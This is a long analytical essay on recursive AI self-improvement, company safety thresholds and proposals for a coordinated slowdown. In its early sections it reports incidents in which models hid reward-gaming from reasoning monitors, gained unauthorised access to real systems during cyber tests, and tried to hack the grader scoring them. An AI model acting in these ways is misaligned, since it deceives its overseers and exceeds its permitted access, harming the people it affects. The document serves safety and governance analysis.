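When training penalizes a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to hide what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run with a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of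 Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar effect in a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, where penalties on a model's reasoning taught it to hide its intent while it continued to game its reward.

Google's mistake is worrying for a self-improvement loop without people because the obvious measure improved. An automated researcher that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have recorded a success and kept the change. But the mistake was in how Google set up the training, and Google disclosed it. The episode is evidence that this kind of training can make a model harder to monitor, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to escape oversight. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in separate tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

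### Misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

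In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the three incidents the company disclosed in July, and a British incident, partly to poor operational security. It also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In the British incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute later replayed the scenario and reported, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower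 the rate of attacks. Confusion about the simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation.

An OpenAI incident involving the AI company Hugging Face is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader evaluating them. A self-improvement loop depends on graders to decide which changes to keep, so an agent that interferes with a grader could make a bad change look good.

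These cases show that capable agents sometimes ignore limits when pursuing a narrow goal, and a loop run by AI would give them such goals many times a day. How often this would happen in ordinary research is unknown. Nine runs in 43 is a poor estimate because cybersecurity tests ask models to break into things, and testers had switched off the usual cyber safeguards in Anthropic's four cases and the British one. None of the incidents involved a model building its successor or showed an agent trying to pass its aims on to a later model.

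Anthropic's search for its own incidents is also relevant to how well people can check AI's work. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth only in August, seven months after it happened, because the agents it had used to find relevant transcripts had missed some. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed without finding any further cases as serious.

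At five minutes per transcript, the second stage would have taken people about 380 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use AI. The result is reassuring if Claude is good at recognising misbehaviour by other Claude models, but these figures alone can't show that it is.

### Flaws that pass to a successor

Anthropic writes in its June essay that today's rare misalignment could compound as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", and lead to a loss of control. The older model might pass on a flaw by writing the new model's training data, grading its answers, or deciding which experiments count as successes.

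Small risks accumulate over many generations of self-improvement. If each generation had a 0.99 probability of preserving the intended aims, independently of the others, the probability that the aims would survive fifty generations would be 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The 0.99 figure is only illustrative, as nobody has measured the real probability.

| Chance that one generation preserves the aims | All 6 generations do | All 50 generations do |
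|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The risk depends as much on the number of generations as on the probability that each one preserves the intended aims. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and assumes only six more generations once RSI takes off. If each generation has a 0.99 probability of preserving the aims, the chance of losing them over six generations is about 6%. That is much lower than 39%, but still a terrible risk if the result were a permanent loss of control.

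Assuming independence could make the illustration too optimistic. A model with slightly wrong aims may be worse at giving its successor the right ones, and more capable models may be harder to test. If the probability of preserving the aims started at 0.99 and fell by 0.001 with each generation, the chance that all fifty generations preserved them would be about 0.17.

The illustration could also be too pessimistic. A method reused in every generation would probably succeed or fail for the same reasons each time. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it always works and a 1% chance that it never does. Then the chance of preserving the aims through all fifty generations is 99%, the same as for a single generation. People can also test each model before it takes over. If their tests caught 80% of failures and the company retrained those models, the chance of preserving the aims through fifty generations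 would rise from 61% to about 90%. A later model might also repair an earlier one's flaw, which the calculation doesn't allow for.

Pachocki gives a reason to think that preserving aims will be difficult. Training can reward good behaviour only in the situations it covers, so developers rely on the model to extend its values to other situations. Pachocki writes that even a model that thinks in a generally aligned way can learn to distort its thinking when later training pushes it toward very hard goals. A loop that trains each generation of models to do better at hard research tasks would apply a lot of that pressure.

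So far, though, alignment has not steadily worsened from one model to the next. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. People directed the development of all these models, so the trend is encouraging about what developers can do now, but it is weak evidence about how well aligned models would be if AI developed them without human direction.

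### The case that automation helps safety

The best counterargument is that the same automation could speed up the work of making AI safe. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. It adds that capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure, defend against dangerous agents and develop new protective measures. In the earlier example, automation would increase both the number of faults that appear and the number the staff can fix.

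Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, in which Claude agents did far better than two human researchers, was alignment research, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. OpenAI also learned from failures in real use. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, it paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into tests. Better results on those tests led to safer behaviour when the model was back in use.

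Progress in AI has also often led to progress in safety. Pachocki points out that learning from human feedback was key to training early assistants, and that chain-of-thought monitoring became possible only with reasoning models. Researchers still lack a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and Pachocki doubts that they will soon find one without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, stopping AI development too early could leave researchers without the tools they need to develop such a theory.

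Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. Some developers or criminals may build dangerous agents whatever the careful companies do, and people will need capable AI to find security flaws before attackers do and stop attacks as they happen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

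An aligned model might also refuse to build a successor whose aims it couldn't verify. In Anthropic's account of full RSI, models could find new solutions to the alignment problem, or be "sufficiently wise to halt development" if they can't. Such a refusal would protect people only if the model was already aligned and could recognise its own limits, so it helps least with the misaligned models that worry supporters of a brake. A halt by one company's model also wouldn't stop other companies.

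John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist who regards RSI in the looser sense as years old, is less alarmed. Fortune quotes him as saying that attempts to have models train and improve new AI systems have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. On this view, full RSI may arrive through many small steps, each giving people a chance to find problems.

How far automation helps safety depends mainly on whether AI can do alignment research as well as it does capabilities research. It may not, because agents do best when a program can score the result, and Pachocki says current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A program can score attempts to speed up training code, but there is no clear score for whether a model will keep good values in situations nobody has tested. People also have to decide whether to trust alignment research by a model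 that may be misaligned. Checking a finding may be easier than producing it, but it still takes people's time.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that automated safety research will be enough. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, doesn't expect people to know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. It thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

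OpenAI itself says the benefits do not mean that rapid RSI is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". A brake also need not stop safety research, because a company could limit how fast it makes models more capable while using agents heavily for monitoring and alignment. This would be difficult because capability and safety research often depend on the same advances, as Pachocki's examples show.

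### A lead that grows

If better models do better research, a company that is slightly ahead might pull further ahead. Suppose one company is six months ahead of a rival and both companies' software is doubling in quality every six months, so the leader's software is twice as good. Two and a half years later, it will still be twice as good if every doubling takes equally long. It will be about ten times as good if each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last (r = 1.2 in the growth model), but only about 1.4 times as good if each takes 1.23 times as long (r = 0.7).

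This assumes that both companies have the same compute and learn nothing from each other. In practice, researchers change jobs, ideas leak, and companies can train models on a stronger model's outputs. Public results don't show a runaway leader yet. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The gap between the companies' unreleased models, which would drive the loop, could be larger.

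A large lead could be dangerous even if the leader's AI did exactly what the company wanted. Pachocki warns that power could become extremely concentrated if a few people with a large computer can do work that once took thousands of experts. Better alignment, the usual answer to an AI system that escapes control, would not reduce this danger.

The prospect of a growing lead also makes braking harder. Anthropic notes that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. A company could wait a few months if the gap would close by itself, but if the gap would grow, even a short wait might put the company at a serious disadvantage, and rivals would have more reason to cheat. The claim that a lead would grow therefore supports a brake that applies to several companies, but a company that expects its rivals to ignore the brake could use the same claim as a reason to race.

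### Building a brake in time

A single company can already stop quickly, as OpenAI did in July. Anthropic says one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change which laboratory leads. To slow down together, several companies would need to agree on conditions and verify that the others are keeping to them.

Developing ways to verify a slowdown could take a long time. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify limits on a complex technology, but says that such regimes, and the trust behind them, took decades to build. Training runs are also far easier to hide than missile silos. If recursive self-improvement could begin within a few years, or within months as some forecasters now think, waiting until then to start work on verification will almost certainly be too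 late.

Even a 10% chance of a runaway could justify preparing a brake, just as people install fire exits in buildings that probably won't burn. But preparation has downsides, and methods designed for today's huge training runs might not suit a loop that improves models in some other way. There may also be more time to prepare than the most aggressive forecasts suggest. Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of its index, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

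Even a working way to slow AI development would be useless if nobody knew when to use it. METR's Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, and Anthropic considers it possible that people won't be able to build and verify tools that show whether alignment is improving or getting worse. A trigger that required clear proof of misalignment might therefore never be met. Companies have mostly tied their triggers to things they can observe sooner, such as how much AI is speeding up their own research.

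## Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made self-improvement a trigger in a safety framework, a public document on how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. For the trigger to work, the framework has to specify a measurable condition, who decides whether the company has met it, and what the company must then do. Most of the public dispute is about whether Anthropic has met its condition, with less attention to how little the company would then have to do.

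### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI R&D, which is easier to assess than the others and could speed up progress in all of them.

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

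- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D and the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes substantially from automating research or engineering, and not from more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

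Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate, because research also depends on other inputs.

In the July version, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress, because the slowdown and the speedup from AI might go on cancelling out. Suppose a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some index. Now that the easy ideas have run out, they would gain only 8 without AI, but they gain 16 with it. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise be, but progress is hardly faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the onset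 of dramatic RSI and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is a sensible way to detect runaway acceleration. But the company in the example already depends on AI for half its progress, which is a good reason to oversee it more closely even if the overall pace is steady.

### What follows once Anthropic meets it

Meeting the threshold does not by itself require a pause. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

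Under Anthropic's current policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable". Anthropic must get a full external review if a risk report covers such a model and the report's public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

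Outside review becomes compulsory only after Anthropic has concluded that it crossed the threshold, though a second opinion would be most useful in deciding that question. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request a review at any time. It had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed the report's section on automated R&D, but a full review under the policy would cover every section.

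The policy commits Anthropic to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument. It must then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

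Neither situation seems to describe late 2026. The first requires clear evidence that nobody else is close, which Anthropic can hardly have when its best public model is roughly tied with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. The second requires strong evidence about the safety of every close rival. In a close race with even one careless competitor, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay, although many people would most want a delay in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision to the company.

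The policy also lists protections that Anthropic plans for this level of capability, including ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of all critical AI development work, and systematic alignment assessments. The list summarises plans set out elsewhere, which Anthropic is already working on. According to its policy updates page, it had launched the security projects by April 2026. Crossing the threshold would make this work more urgent but add little new work.

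Anthropic sets a much higher standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this level should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, and that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use them to cause a catastrophe. It should also consider whether AI systems, which may have done much of the analysis, have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations unilaterally.

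### Has Anthropic crossed it?

The main dispute is not about the first way of meeting the threshold. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, METR (2026) found that the model did substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D.

The dispute is about acceleration. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web notes that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated by then, so they no longer registered gains. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, Anthropic also showed that its models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly, though it said they had not met the definition of doubling.

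In November, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also considered the risk from those models low. These views are compatible, because an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger is high.

Anthropic's published estimates kept rising in the autumn.

| Date (2026) | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
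| 1 September | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Acceleration "in line with current trends" |
| September | System card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Autumn | System card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, the safety document accompanying a new model, assessed the risk from automated R&D as low and rated the model well below the company's human researchers and engineers. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from Mowshowitz. When METR (2026) evaluated that model, it asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

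Then, in early November, Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement, which Cotra quotes, was in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. Companies have legal reasons to warn investors about risks, so the wording could be more cautious than Anthropic's real view. It also implies that Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold met.

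Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. The second condition is much easier to satisfy than the first because the policy requires only that a substantial contribution from AI be *plausible*. METR thought AI had caused most of the speed-up and saw no clear bottleneck ahead.

The first condition is harder to judge. METR's main analysis implies that Anthropic's models now gain about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before, which is just short of the required doubling. If the earlier rate were 14.5, progress would have exactly doubled, and the data are far too imprecise to distinguish 14.5 from 15.

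The policy also compares the new rate with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR measured the average between March 2024 and October 2025. A faster earlier period would raise the threshold. It is also unclear whose progress counts. If "observed" includes other companies' models, the relevant estimate may be closer to the 1.4 that METR got when it included them, which is well short of a doubling.

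Mythos 5.2's system card, released on 9 November, did not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his section on the card's treatment of automated R&D "We Are Being Gaslit Here". On the published evidence, Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that reasonable people can disagree.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

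The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, one for acceleration and one for automation. The company calls them Critical Capability Levels.

| Threshold | Condition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and delay in two competitive situations |
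| OpenAI: High | As much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use, and stronger security |
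| Google DeepMind: automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same review, with stricter security |

OpenAI is the only one of the three to attach an explicit halt to a self-improvement threshold, but the threshold is very high, as a simplified calculation by Cotra illustrates. It assumes that compute multipliers used to supply two thirds of progress and that training compute grows no faster than before. For overall progress to go five times as fast, researchers would then have to find multipliers seven times as fast. This would take 49 times the labour if labour and experiment compute are equally important and experiments get no extra compute. Doubling the pace of overall progress would take only about six times the labour. A company could therefore go well beyond Anthropic's threshold and still be far from the point where OpenAI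 promises to halt. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's High threshold is closer to being reached. In February 2026, the company judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached it. Seven months later, it announced that it had met its goal of building an AI research intern, which is a lower bar than the threshold's standard of a mid-career engineer. But its researchers often run several agents at once, and on some projects four intern-level agents working all night may help as much as one engineer. How OpenAI counts that help could determine whether its current models cross the threshold.

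Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold uses the word "substantially" instead of a number. This avoids disputes over near misses, such as 1.9 against a threshold of 2, but leaves wide room for disagreement about what the word means. Its automation threshold is easier to meet than Anthropic's in scope, because AI has to replace only a single team, which can be any team, rather than the whole research staff. But it is stricter on cost, because the AI must cost about the same as the human team, while Anthropic allows up to five times as much.

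Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%, a forecast that depends on what Google reports as well as on what its models can do.

Meta's initial *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated AI research.

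### Problems with using a rate

A rate of progress takes time to measure. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. After three months, the newest model is less than four points above the old trend, which could be luck. After six months, it is 7.5 points above, and the company can be more confident that the pace has changed. But by then the company has made a year's progress in half a year, and the models it is worried about have been helping with research throughout.

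Anthropic's wording partly deals with this, because *expecting* a doubling is enough to meet the threshold. But that requires a forecast, and a company that prefers not to meet the threshold can usually find a reasonable forecast that keeps it below.

The reporting schedule can add to the delay. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each covers the situation up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic crossed the threshold the day after one report's cut-off date, the first scheduled report to cover the crossing could come about seven months later. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but this deadline runs from the determination, not the crossing.

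The baseline will also get harder to agree on. Nobody at a frontier developer is likely to work without AI again, so the comparison depends on data from 2025 and earlier, when the models were much weaker and the best tests were different. Estimating how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI is even harder, because it means guessing how many ideas its researchers would have found by themselves.

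When estimates are this uncertain, a threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have had to act on this result if it were required to act whenever it couldn't rule out a factor of 2, but not if it were required to act only when confident that the factor was above 2. The policy specifies neither rule and leaves the choice to whoever decides whether the threshold has been met.

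At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to develop or deploy as a result. They then inform the board and the Trust, but need both to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. A company that is about to sell shares has a financial interest in these decisions. As internal checks, at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted report, and staff can report possible violations anonymously.

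The company also writes the threshold, and can change it with its board's approval after consulting the Trust. The Next Web describes one such change. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons originally applied to AI that could give attackers significant help, but now applies only to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic said its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

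Changes like this can be reasonable, because early definitions are often poor. The July revision of the acceleration threshold addressed a real ambiguity, and it doesn't help Anthropic much now that the overall pace has risen. But outsiders can't easily tell a better definition from a more convenient one, especially when the change comes as models approach the old threshold. A company could reduce suspicion by still reporting results under the previous definition for a year.

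A company can also pass a fixed threshold without any single step looking unusual, for example by going from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 to 2.1. Even if each new model's effect is "in line with current trends", the trend itself may be accelerating. If nothing is required at 1.9, everyone has a strong incentive to argue over small differences in the measurement. Smaller obligations at lower levels would help. For instance, an outside review could become compulsory at 1.5, well before a delay was considered. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements.

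### Drawing the line by configuration

Jackson, director for AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, instead asks which configurations of an AI system call for stronger safeguards. A configuration includes what the system is allowed to do and where people are involved, so a company can know it before the system starts work.

For example, a company could require stronger safeguards before it allows any agent to start a large training run without approval, change the grader that scores its own work, or put a new model in charge of the next round of research. An inspector could check permissions and logs to see whether an agent can do or has done any of these things, without needing to know how fast models were improving in 2024.

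Anthropic's policy already has a small rule of this kind. Its risk reports must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, whatever the model's acceleration factor. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs, which could help an outside reviewer check whether the company follows the rule.

A threshold based on configuration would miss some of what one based on the rate of progress can detect. If progress became four times as fast while people still approved every training run, the configuration would not change, but safety researchers would have far less time to find faults. A framework could use both kinds of threshold, since they cover different dangers.

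Human approval can also become a formality. Suppose an engineer used to spend a day checking a proposed training run and now approves twenty a day, at a few minutes each. The permissions have not changed, and the logs still show a person's approval for every run. To catch this, the rule would have to cover how much checking each approval involves. For instance, it could require the engineer to explain the main change, and require that a faulty proposal occasionally be planted to test whether the engineer rejects it.

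## Proposals for a shared slowdown, and the objections

Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that a pause is credible only if it is clear what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions are met. Most proposals since then leave at least one of these unspecified. The most specific proposal would make developers wait before using a new model to help build the next one, but it would probably gain much less time than Amodei, its best-known supporter, hopes.

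### From a conditional offer to a waiting period

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down or pause, but only if its rivals verifiably did the same. If every company made that offer, it's possible that none would ever slow down, because each would be waiting for proof that the others had started. Anthropic therefore said it would help build systems for verifying a slowdown, including ways to stop anyone from secretly using the slowdown to get ahead.

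*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made this request, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The statement later reached 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which may be why so many senior people at rival companies could sign.

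Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, calls for a slowdown. It proposes that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and commits Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

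Later that month, a group of heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel welcomed the leaders' recognition that companies can't manage the risks alone and their call for an international governance institution, but wanted much faster action. Brakel argued that countries should press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement (RSI) immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had already urged this.

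Brakel's short statement leaves open who would decide that the research was good enough and what counts as RSI. A limit would cover most of the coding at Anthropic if the term is used loosely, but nothing yet if it is used strictly.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned the September plan into an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, lists its five parts:

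- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- A significantly more capable model can't help to improve the next one until a waiting period has passed. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
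- Capability thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security have not kept up.

Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. During that time, it won't use a frontier-advancing model for research on making future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest.

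OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on the same day, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove their safety measures work before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

| Proposal (2026) | What triggers it | What lifts it | Who adjudicates |
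|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer, June | Rivals near the frontier verifiably slow down | Not specified | Not specified |
| Employees' statement, July | Not specified, as it requests only the tools | Not specified | Not specified |
| Future of Life Institute, September | Nothing further, since limits would start at once | Research that makes RSI safe | Not specified, beyond independent and binding oversight |
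| Amodei's waiting period, November | A significantly more capable frontier model | 60 to 90 days | Government, under a new law |
| Anthropic's own waiting period, November | A model that advances the frontier | 14 days | Anthropic |

### How much time a wait would buy

Amodei describes the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". In a nuclear reactor, control rods absorb neutrons so that the chain reaction continues without speeding up out of control. Similarly, research would continue during the wait, but with the previous model.

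Suppose a new model would make research 1.25 times as fast as the old one does. During a 60-day waiting period, the company uses the old model to do work that would have taken 48 days with the new one, so it loses 12 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows a company most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when a runaway is most likely.

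The wait also limits the pace of recursive self-improvement. If every model has to wait 60 days before it helps build its successor, there can be only about six generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 14-day wait allows 26.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the rule to a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Those figures depend on the model's many assumptions, but on almost any assumptions it would be difficult to get the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September from waiting periods alone. If six more generations remain, as Häggström assumes, and all research stops during every wait, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months in total, and 14-day waits would add less than three months.

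A company could also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them "significant". Legislators would have to decide how much better a model must be to count as new, and whether gains from a better harness count too.

### Bills, laws and talks between governments

Anthropic's current slowdown measures are voluntary, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to slow down.

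In September, lawmakers in Washington were more willing than before to regulate AI development, though *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) warned that the process might not be quick. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the House bill H.R. 9925 as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

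On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a more direct attempt to slow self-improvement, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. The first would limit the share of a developer's compute that can go to frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The second would impose a waiting period whenever a developer changes a frontier model's weights. During that period, the developer could train or evaluate the model, serve it to customers, and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI R&D.

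Starting the waiting period at any change to the weights avoids disputes over what counts as a significant improvement. But the bill doesn't yet specify the compute limit or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much it would slow a company down.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they criticize it, mainly because both mechanisms cover only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A company could do its AI research with a smaller model, and they think a new small model can probably already beat the older, larger models that the company could still use under a wait of several months. The problem would grow with time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained just under the limit in two years will be as good as one that needs nine times as much compute today.

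Other gaps would remain even if legislators removed that exemption. A start-up could use a developer's new model for AI research during the wait, and the results might reach the developer. A developer can also choose the method of counting operations that makes its research share look smallest. Independent checks of the reported figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the compute limit takes effect.

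Talks between governments are at a much earlier stage. Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". A ban on full RSI would fit China's phrase, but so would much weaker rules, and neither account included a limit on self-improvement.

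### Why a pause is harder to verify than a missile treaty

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch crews destroy them, and finding even one afterwards would have proved a violation.

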